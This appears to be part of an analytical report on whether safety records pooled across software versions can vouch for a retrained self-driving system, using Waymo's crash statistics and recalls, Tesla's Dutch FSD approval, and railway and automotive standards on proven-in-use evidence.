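The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million rider-only miles, driven without a human driver. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports reductions of 96% in those collisions and 85% in suspected serious injuries.

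Waymo's current safety page covers nearly five times that distance, with 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The page shows confidence intervals only as bars on charts. The counts in this table follow from the page's percentages and differences, and applying the Poisson method Waymo uses for its crash rates to those counts gives approximate intervals.

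| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These intervals don't account for uncertainty in the human figures, which are partly estimates. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes missing from police records, and weights it by where its own vehicles drive, but it cannot yet adjust for time of day. Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, also suggest a lower injury rate for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the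 overall driving population. Waymo gives no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers would have on similar streets. It is less clear which software versions produced that result. The page doesn't state how many releases it pools or split the results by release. File names in the data's release notes, published by Waymo (2025), show that the pool starts in September 2020. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), dates the fifth-generation system from March 2022. A later NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers both fifth- and sixth-generation systems in vehicles capable of driverless operation. The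 pool therefore spans almost six years and at least two generations, probably three. If Waymo had issued a release every six weeks, like the hypothetical fleet, the total would combine about 50 versions.

Waymo gives three reasons for pooling the miles: splitting them would leave too few for a sound comparison, most of them are recent because the fleet has grown, and researchers routinely pool different products, such as several manufacturers' emergency brakes. Most of the miles are indeed recent. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) puts the total at 127 million through September 2025, so Waymo drove more than half of its 271 million miles in the following nine months. But even nine months can include half a dozen releases. Pooling emergency brakes shows whether the technology has helped so far, but it doesn't show whether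 next year's model will help.

### How a bad version can hide in a good average

A pooled rate weights each version by its miles, so the newest version has little effect on it at first, even though that version now carries the passengers.

Suppose Waymo's next version drives 24 million miles before its replacement arrives. That would take about six weeks. Waymo's total grew from 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June, or 3.9 million a week. (The 270 million miles that Waymo announced in September ran only to June, so the detection times for the hypothetical fleet, at 4 million miles a week, fit Waymo better than those based on the date of the announcement.) This table shows what the new version would do to the 82% reduction in injury crashes:

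| New version's injury-crash rate | Expected injury crashes in 24 million miles | Pooled reduction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the past average | 16 | 82% |
| Twice the average | 32 | 81% |
| Five times the average | 81 | 76% |
| Same as human drivers | 91 | 75% |

A version no safer than a human driver would thus lower Waymo's published reduction by one percentage point, to 75%. Outsiders would see only that change, but Waymo can count each version's crashes separately and would very probably notice 32 injury crashes where it expected 16.

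Waymo's published crash reductions have barely changed. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported 83% fewer airbag crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A hundred million miles later, both figures were 82%. A pooled average would be this steady if every version were equally safe, but also if the versions' crash rates had varied and the differences had roughly cancelled out.

Outsiders can learn a little more by subtracting one update from the next. EVwire reports that by the end of March, Waymo had had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and by the end of June, 841 fewer. Allowing for rounding, Waymo's vehicles had about 23 to 33 injury crashes in those three months, or 0.45 to 0.65 per million miles, slightly better than the long-run rate of 0.67. The estimate is rough because Waymo may have revised older cases or its methods between updates, and the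 three months still cover several software versions.

Crashes that other drivers cause can also make a change in Waymo's own driving harder to detect. If Waymo's driving caused one in five of its injury crashes, a software version that doubled those crashes would raise the total by only 20%. The mix of crash types may be more informative. Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 (48%) were front-to-rear collisions, compared with 17% of the crashes expected of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares such mixes because this requires no mileage data, though it gives no crash rates. A researcher could use the same method to look for a sudden shift after a software release. Waymo publishes the date of each crash, but its safety page does not list release dates.

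### The release-process argument

A pooled record may still say something about the next version, because the same company will build and approve it. The argument goes:

1. The company's process for developing, testing and approving software has so far produced versions that are, on average, much safer than human drivers.
2. The next version will come from the same process.
3. So the next version will probably be much safer than human drivers too.

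Waymo similarly argues that its crash record validates its approval process after the fact and builds confidence that the process will give similar results in new areas. To approve a particular release, it relies on its acceptance criteria and safety case.

The argument allows versions to have different rates. It assumes only that the next version's rate is like a random draw from the range of rates that earlier versions had. Miles driven by earlier versions then count as evidence, but they count for less the more the rates vary between versions.

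Let N be the pooled miles, μ the average event rate, and c the standard deviation of the versions' rates as a fraction of μ. Someone who uses the pooled rate to predict the next version's rate faces two sources of error. Chance variation in the pooled count contributes a relative variance of 1/(Nμ), and real differences between versions contribute c². Driving m miles on the new version itself would leave a relative variance of 1/(mμ). Setting the two equal gives the number of new miles that the old record is worth:

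m = 1 / (1/N + μc²).

For Waymo's 271 million miles, the formula gives:

| Spread between versions (c) | Worth for predicting injury crashes | Worth for predicting serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 271 million miles | 271 million miles |
| 10% | 96 million | 263 million |
| 25% | 22 million | 228 million |
| 50% | 5.8 million | 155 million |
| 100% | 1.5 million | 68 million |

If rates typically vary by 50% from version to version, the whole record predicts the next version's injury-crash rate no better than a week and a half of driving with that version. For serious injuries, matching the record's predictive value would take far more driving than any one version is likely to do, because a short record of such rare events contains almost no information. Insurers use credibility weighting to solve a similar problem, deciding how much weight to give a customer's past claims.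 *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this method to changes in operating conditions, using Waymo's published mileage as its example.

The weak point is c, which only Waymo could estimate for injury crashes. Three crashes are too few for anyone to estimate it for serious injuries, where it may well be larger. A new fault that caused one serious crash every 50 million miles would nearly triple Waymo's serious-injury rate but raise its rate for all injury crashes by only about 3%.

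Even so, the argument is fairly convincing for common injuries, because the margin over human drivers is large. With c at 50%, a version would have to be nine standard deviations worse than average to reach the human rate. The record is therefore a good reason to expect an ordinary next release to injure fewer people than human drivers would. But the argument cannot rule out an occasional very bad release, because evidence about those depends on the number of releases rather than the number of miles. Even if none of 50 releases were bad, the zero-event bound on the share of bad releases would be 6%.

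The second premise is undermined when a company replaces separate modules with one jointly trained network, or moves its software to new sensors, because the next version no longer resembles a random draw from the old ones. The relevant record is then the outcomes of earlier architecture changes, and Waymo's pool probably contains only two changes of generation. Even if both had gone perfectly, that record would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 78% of such changes being harmful.

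The company would still have its engineers, test tracks and acceptance criteria, which might catch a bad version of any design. However, engineers add tests for failures they have already seen, and a new architecture may fail in other ways.

### Tesla's safety ratios

Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, summarizes a Reuters review of correspondence with officials in Sweden and the Netherlands, whom Tesla was trying to persuade in its push for wider European approval. Tesla and its executives have claimed that Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than a human driver, but Reuters found several invalid comparisons behind that figure. According to one slide, cars using the system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Researchers objected that this comparison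 assumes Teslas using the system would replace every vehicle on US roads and that each would be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced.

Stan reports both ratios without specifying a version. They can't describe version 15, because Tesla started sending it to customers five months after the Reuters review appeared. Drivers were also supervising the software during those miles, so the ratios don't measure the software alone.

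Comparing the ratio across versions could also mislead, because owners may use each version differently. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in towns and 0.5 on motorways. If they drive equally far on each, they average 1.25. A system that is as safe as they are on both kinds of road, but drives 90% of its miles on motorways, would average 0.65 and look almost twice as safe. If the next version handled town streets more smoothly and owners began to use it equally on both, its crash rate would rise to 1.25, although it was no less safe on either.

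Tesla's claim that version 15 improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold is closer to what an assessor needs, because it compares one version with another. The precision of that figure depends on the sample size. Suppose the earlier version needed a critical intervention every 2,000 miles, and version 15 needed ten in 500,000 test miles. The improvement would be 25-fold, with a 95% interval from about 14-fold to 52-fold.

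How Tesla chose the sample also matters. If engineers took 1,000 recorded cases that the earlier version had failed and version 15 failed only 40 of them, they could also report a 25-fold improvement, but that figure would leave out every new failure caused by retraining. In October 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported that NHTSA was investigating Full Self-Driving and that senators were pressing Tesla for safety data on it.

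### The release that drove past school buses

The clearest public case of an update that broke working behaviour is Waymo's release of 20 August 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that vehicles would stop or begin to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or stop arm out, then drive on before the bus had finished its stop. State laws require drivers to wait because children may be crossing.

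Waymo had designed its software to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. Earlier releases had the same feature without the fault. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it sometimes treated the waiting vehicle as blocking the bus. The vehicle then drove on to clear the way. Waymo does not say whether the change involved retraining a network, but the new predictions caused a fault in an existing feature, much as new perception can cause faults in an unchanged planner.

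Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, but Waymo only later traced that event to the fault. Waymo's published totals suggest the fleet had driven about 3 million miles between the wide deployment and that event. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). That month, Waymo's engineers studied a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, a company committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule. The fleet had by then driven about 20 million miles since the wide deployment.

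Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November and linked 12 police citations to the fault. Its cars had driven about 30 million miles by then, so there was about one citation every 2.5 million miles. None of the events led to a collision, so Waymo's crash statistics would have looked the same without the fault.

### Fixes that left incidents behind

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo said in December 2025 that it believed its software fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin, Texas, school district had documented 23 illegal passes with bus cameras, and that violations had continued after the recall.

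In one of these, on 12 January 2026, the vehicle did stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, says that the vehicle then sent a remote worker a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the vehicle drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. The November fix may have worked as intended here without preventing the violation, because it addressed a different cause.

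In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The incident rate could still have fallen, because the fleet drove about 30 million miles from mid-September to 17 November 2025, before the fix, and about 121 million from then to the end of June 2026. At a constant incident rate, about 80% of the incidents in that whole period would have come after the fix. If 60% did, the rate per mile would have fallen by nearly two thirds.

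The public evidence cannot settle this. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's total count is hidden and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. School holidays also distort any comparison by mileage, because school buses don't run then.

Waymo's problems with freeway construction zones followed a similar pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It attributed the events to software that failed to recognize the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other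 hazards, or both. New software addressed both causes, and every driverless vehicle had it by 29 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the next recall lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The fleet had driven roughly 50 million miles between the end of the June update and the first listed incident, although only some of those miles were on freeways. Waymo described the circumstances as unusual, so the June software may have fixed the problems it was written for and failed in other situations.

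Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents in the new recall. Its safety page compares crashes only with those on surface streets, so the crash reductions it reports are not evidence about freeways.

These incidents also came in clusters. On 18 May, seven vehicles made the same kind of mistake, as vehicles running the same software may do when they meet the same cones. Seven such events are closer to one independent observation than to seven, but the Poisson intervals for a fleet's record assume that events are independent. If events tend to cluster, the true uncertainty is greater than those intervals show.

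### Faults that outlast many releases

Some faults are not specific to one update. Waymo's recall of May 2025 covers 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. According to NHTSA's copy of the filing, Waymo had already identified such collisions as an area for improvement before the regulator began investigating in May 2024. Waymo improved the software over several updates, ending with the release of 7 November 2024. The recall applies to all fifth-generation software before that release, back to March 2022, and gives no mileage.

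Bad results, like good ones, can therefore carry over from one version to the next. An assessor who discarded the old record after each update would have lost the evidence that these vehicles sometimes hit gates.

A weakness can even persist through a change of hardware. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo vehicle on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. Waymo's recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations. By then the pooled record had reached about 230 million miles. Waymo restricted driving when and where the risk of flooding was high, and was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall report in May.

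Other faults appear almost at once. In October 2021, Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta within about a day of releasing it, after drivers reported false collision warnings and needless automatic braking. Only a limited group of customers had the software, but the fault was frequent enough for them to notice quickly.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate of harmful updates

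For a no-worse claim, an assessor would like to know how often past updates made a system less safe. Recalls show that the answer is not never, but they can't supply the percentage. If the public knows of h harmful updates out of u, and a harmful update has a probability d of becoming publicly known, the estimated share of harmful updates is

h / (u × d).

In the Waymo recalls described here, only the August 2025 release is identified as the one in which a fault first appeared, so the number of known harmful updates, h, is 1. Waymo does not publish the total number of updates, u. If it issued between 25 and 200, and between 10% and 100% of harmful updates become known, the share of updates that are harmful could be anywhere from 0.5% to 40%.

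Whether a fault is discovered depends heavily on who is watching for it. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing illegally, and the district reports violations to the police. No comparable system records how often a robotaxi brakes too late for a cyclist and narrowly misses. A company may also fix a fault in a routine release before anyone outside notices, and a recall can come long after the fix. Waymo released a fix for software that had caused its cars to hit gates, then recalled the older software about six months later, saying it did so to meet its reporting obligations.

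Classifying updates as harmful or harmless is also difficult. The August release created a fault around school buses, but it may have prevented more dangerous events elsewhere than it caused. If so, it was no worse than its predecessor in the probability theorems' sense, despite the recall. An assessor could judge this only by knowing which events the update prevented as well as which it caused, and recall reports describe only the events it caused.

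Waymo and Tesla could estimate the share from their own data. They would need the release date and mileage of every version, consistently defined event counts, and a comparison of each version with its predecessor on the same roads. They would also have to include versions that caused no trouble, which never appear in a recall report.

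## What approval bodies accept after an update

Engineers reused components with good operating records long before software drove cars, and standards bodies wrote rules for when such a record counts as evidence. Vehicle law mostly covers instead whether an update changes anything an authority has approved. Neither kind of rule was written for retrained networks.

### Proven in use

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts operating history as "proven in use" evidence. The history must come from one specific configuration of the component, used in conditions that are the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. Engineers often shorten this to "identical system, identical conditions".

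Schäbe and Braband (2015) explain the basis for the rule in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*. They treat software as deterministic, so a fault causes a failure only when a particular sequence of inputs triggers it. If triggers are rare and independent, and the pattern of inputs stays the same, a limit theorem shows that failures occur at a constant average rate. The zero-event bound requires this stationarity. A change to the software ends it, and Schäbe and Braband conclude that a component with a bug fix usually has to count as a different component. They also mention models in which the failure rate changes over time, but using those models requires evidence of how it changes.

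One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. By their rough estimate, the machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first overdose. Even if each treatment counted as an hour of operation, this would be only a sixth of the 300,000 failure-free hours that IEC 61508 asks for at SIL 1, the lowest of its four safety integrity levels. (The zero-event bound gives the same 300,000 hours for a limit of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.)

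The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit that had worked on every Ariane 4 flight. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, which caused the old software to fail on the first flight in 1996. A driving network with unchanged weights could similarly fail in a new city if conditions there differ from those it was tested in.

Related standards are less strict about changes. For its two highest safety integrity levels (SIL), the railway signalling standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation and two years of experience. It also recommends documenting even minor changes, so it allows some changes if the manufacturer records them. But demonstrating the SIL 4 limit of one dangerous failure per 100 million hours would take 300 times as many failure-free hours, so most of the confidence has to come from how engineers designed and checked the system.

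ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, accepts an earlier product's record as safety evidence for a new one if the two are identical or have "a very high degree of commonality". A retrained network may have the same architecture, sensors and code as its predecessor and still differ in every weight. Whether the two networks have enough in common depends on how differently they drive, and the standard doesn't say how to measure that.

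The proven-in-use clause would rarely help anyway. At ISO 26262's highest level, it requires 1.2 billion hours without an incident that could violate a safety goal, and that gives only 70% confidence. At 30 miles an hour, this is 36 billion miles, or about 170 years of driving for the hypothetical fleet. ISO 26262 also addresses malfunctions, which don't include a network computing exactly what its weights specify and still misjudging a cyclist. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases.

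### At least as safe as before

A French railway rule requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to its predecessor. "Globally" refers to total risk, so a new signalling system may handle one hazard worse if it reduces other risks enough to compensate. In effect, the new system must be no worse overall, but the rule specifies no confidence level for that claim. The old system's record sets the required level of safety but is not evidence that the new system meets it.

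The European Union's common safety method for railways requires a company that proposes a safety-related change to first decide whether the change is significant. The company considers how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, and whether it could monitor and reverse the change. A significant change requires a full risk assessment and an independent assessor.

The company must also consider recent changes that it judged insignificant at the time. This criterion, called additionality, stops it from splitting one large change into many small ones. Car makers that fine-tune a network every few weeks would benefit from a similar rule, because doubts about successive updates accumulate.

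### Safety cases that change with the software

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no minimum mileage or pass mark. After a change, the developer must do a change-impact analysis and repair the affected parts of the argument. The developer also chooses safety performance indicators, measurements that could prove a claim in the safety case wrong. For example, if the safety case claims that the vehicle brakes for non-existent objects less than once in 10,000 miles, fleet data can refute this within days of a release.

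Under UL 4600, miles driven before an update count as evidence if the developer can argue they are still relevant. This is more realistic than the strict rule, but it depends on a good argument and on an assessor willing to reject a bad one. The change-impact analysis also gives little guidance for an end-to-end network.

ISO has since published guidance for machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles, covers training data, evidence about the trained model and monitoring after release, and treats retraining as a return to earlier development steps. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on the safety of a complete automated driving system. Neither document has a formula for converting miles driven before retraining into an equivalent number of miles driven afterward.

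### What the law counts as a change

In countries that apply the United Nations' vehicle regulations, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation 156 governs software updates, mainly by regulating the manufacturer's own process. Before each release, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the update affects any approved system, adds or alters functions, or affects safe operation. If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority.

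Under Regulation 156, approved software has an identification number. The manufacturer has to change this number only if a modification leads to an extended or new approval. Two sets of weights can therefore have the same number, and a record kept under that number may cover several versions.

UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person supervises. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft regulation on automated driving systems, which covers vehicles that drive themselves. The UN's vehicle forum was due to vote on the draft that June, and adoption would bring it into force in early 2027.

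California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the proposed text of the state's revised permit rules. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but plans to start the full approval scheme only in the second half of 2027. China's industry ministry requires manufacturers to file updates before release, and it must approve any update to automated driving at level 3 or above, where the driver no longer has to watch the road.

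| Rules | Change that needs approval | Who decides | Evidence required | Mileage from earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | One that affects an approved system | Manufacturer first, then the approval authority | Records of the manufacturer's assessment; an audited update process | No rule |
| UN Regulation 171 | One that the authority judges to need an extended or new approval | Approval authority | Safety documentation, track and road tests, reports from use | No rule on combining versions |
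| UN draft on automated driving | As for Regulation 171 | Approval authority | Audited safety management, safety case, tests, monitoring in use | May support the safety case, with no set weight |
| California (proposed text) | Changes to the permit's operational parameters | Department of Motor Vehicles | Updated safety case and a minimum test mileage | Not excluded; test miles are not tied to one version |
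| Great Britain (2024 Act) | Left to detailed rules | Secretary of State | Proof that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Not settled |
| China | Changes to registered technical parameters; any update to automated driving at level 3 or above | Industry ministry | Filing before release; test results if safety performance changes | No rule |

None of these rules treats retraining as a separate category. A change in the vehicle's functions, its technical parameters or the conditions in which it may drive usually triggers a new approval. Retraining can change how a vehicle behaves at every junction without changing any of these on paper. The main exception is China's approval requirement for automated driving, which applies to the update itself.

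Under United States federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can release software without a regulator's prior approval (Electrek, 2026). The regulator can act afterwards, for example through recalls.

California requires test miles for deployment permits, but the safety case still has to supply nearly all the evidence. A car maker needs 50,000 autonomous test miles for a first deployment permit and 25,000 for an amendment. Heavy-truck makers need 250,000 for an amendment and may drive up to 200,000 of those in other states. By the zero-event bound, 25,000 miles without a crash would only show that the crash rate is below 12,000 per 100 million miles, which is more than 60 times RAND's figure for reported crashes by human drivers.

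A first application must also list collisions and hard-braking events from the previous 12 months. A fleet with a six-week release cycle would have used about nine versions in that time.

The proposed text would also require manufacturers to certify that they will offer software updates at least once a year, or as necessary to improve safety. They could not let a privately owned vehicle drive itself until it has the available safety updates. An operator that froze its software for 69 weeks to collect enough miles on one version could break these rules.

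### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, granted the first European approval of an end-to-end driving network, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that the approval followed 18 months of testing against more than 400 requirements.

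Some features conflicted with Regulation 171. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as technology that meets the current requirements. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, explains that some exemptions were necessary because the law is written for separate systems or functions, while Tesla's end-to-end system works as a single entity. Tesla requests five exemptions in *Article 39*, its published evidence. One would let the system start manoeuvres such as lane changes on motorways without asking the driver to put their hands on the wheel.

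The Article 39 test resembles the railway rule, but it compares the new technology with existing requirements rather than with the previous version, so a version could pass and still be worse than the one before it. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a comparison between test cars using the system in Europe and recent Teslas without it.

### Which version and which miles

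In its public explanations, RDW does not name the version it approved. *The Netherlands Becomes First European Country to Approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026), a repost of The Next Web's article, gives it as 2026.3.6. Tesla numbers a car's whole software package this way, so outsiders still cannot tell which set of weights RDW tested.

RDW says it carried out more than 1,000 test runs, spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres (about 1.1 million miles) of European driving. Tesla's file reports 994,000 European miles with trained drivers and no collision caused by the system's performance. By the zero-event bound, the rate of such collisions is at most about three per million miles. On the same mix of roads, European customers driving Teslas manually, with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, would have had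 about one collision of any cause in that distance. A system only as safe as those drivers would have no collisions over that distance about 36% of the time. The European miles are therefore consistent with the system being as safe as those drivers, but also with a collision rate nearly three times theirs.

Tesla has far more mileage from North America, nearly 2 billion miles in 2025 alone. It compared the major-collision rate over those miles with the rate for European customers driving manually with active safety features. The North American rate was 43% lower on main roads outside the motorway network and 16% lower on busier urban streets, with no detectable difference on motorways or minor local roads.

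But when RDW granted the approval, it said that the American version is "NOT comparable" to the European one. If so, the American miles come from different software in different traffic, and a strict proven-in-use rule would exclude them. In its later account of the comparison, RDW mentions only cars driven in Europe and does not explain what weight, if any, it gave the American miles.

Tesla's European data also combine versions. On minor local roads, the cars' automatic emergency braking activated 37 times in 54,000 miles, slightly more often per mile than in manually driven Teslas. Tesla says this figure is imprecise partly because of "multiple software versions", including a move from version 13 to version 14 around October 2025. More miles would narrow the statistical range but would not show which version braked too often.

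The American record has a similar problem because it pools miles driven on different software versions. On busier urban streets, major collisions with the system in use fell from 0.67 per million miles in 2024 to 0.38 in 2025, and Tesla suggests that software updates contributed. If they did, the pooled miles understate the safety of the latest version. Tesla also attributes a shift towards non-motorway driving to version 13, so the mix of roads changed along with the software.

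One part of the evidence, Tesla's route tests, would be easy to repeat. Tesla drove fixed routes in six European cities 611 times and scored each encounter with a junction, crossing or other listed feature. Drivers intervened in about 2,270 of 233,000 encounters, or 1%, although Tesla classed none of these interventions as safety-critical. An authority could require the same routes for every retrained version and compare the failures for each feature. At stop signs, where 7% of encounters failed, even a few hundred repeat encounters would reveal a large regression, but they would provide little evidence about rare crashes.

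### How RDW handled a later change

*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested. Drivers could previously let the system exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and the maximum is now 10%. A Chinese news report, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026), adds that the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts and that the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

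According to the report, RDW assessed the changes and found no negative effect on how the system works or how the car drives. Because the existing approval still applied under the same conditions, RDW did not amend it, but did inform the nine other EU countries that had adopted it.

An update can reach cars in ten countries without a change to the approval. That is reasonable for a lower speed cap, whose effects engineers can list and check, but a retrained network would need a different kind of assessment. RDW has not published how it would decide whether a retrained network needs new tests, or how many of the earlier test results it would accept.

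RDW monitors the system in use. Regulation 171 requires a report at least once a year, and RDW has temporarily made this monthly. By June 2026, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents". European Tesla drivers without the system would have had about four major collisions over that distance. RDW does not define "relevant incidents". If the term covers every major collision, a clean record is fairly good evidence for the safety of the system and its drivers together, but the evidence is weaker if it covers only collisions that the system caused. The monthly reports would be more useful for judging updates if they gave the distance driven with each software version.

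### The closed file

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organization in Brussels, asked nine questions in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), including whether RDW would publish the evidence behind its safety claim and how it monitors the system on the road. None of the questions was about which version the approval covers or what happens when Tesla retrains the system. In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, ETSC wrote that no public evidence yet supported RDW's claim that the system contributes positively to road safety.

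Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Tesla had also blacked out the software version in its reports to the American regulator on two fatal crashes in which its driver assistance was engaged. Without the version, an outside researcher cannot tell whether a crash is evidence about Tesla's current software or a version it has since replaced.

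*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla pushed RDW to scale back its review of FSD and objected to a €365,000 bill, based on emails obtained by Reuters. After Reuters reported that researchers considered Tesla's safety figures misleading, the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval, according to *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). RDW denied having received misleading data, according to *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (NL Times, 2026).

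RDW has responded to demands for openness by saying that it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. It says it checked that Tesla's data were complete and accurate, had its own experts review the statistics, and did not rely on the manufacturer's information alone. That answers the charge that it merely accepted Tesla's figures. But RDW could probably publish the version number, the miles driven on that version and its rule for later updates without revealing how the network works.

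Other authorities also depend on RDW's judgement. ETSC reports that at a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the reports from countries that adopt its approval. RDW replied that if a situation arose in such a country, it would contact the authorities there to discuss it.

ETSC's *Q&A* (1 December 2026) says that EU member states may vote on an EU-wide approval on 15 December. If they authorize it, the European Commission must start adapting the ordinary rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that a closed committee would in effect be setting policy for all such systems. The adapted rules will be open to every manufacturer and could specify which tests a retrained network must repeat and when miles driven with an earlier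 version count.
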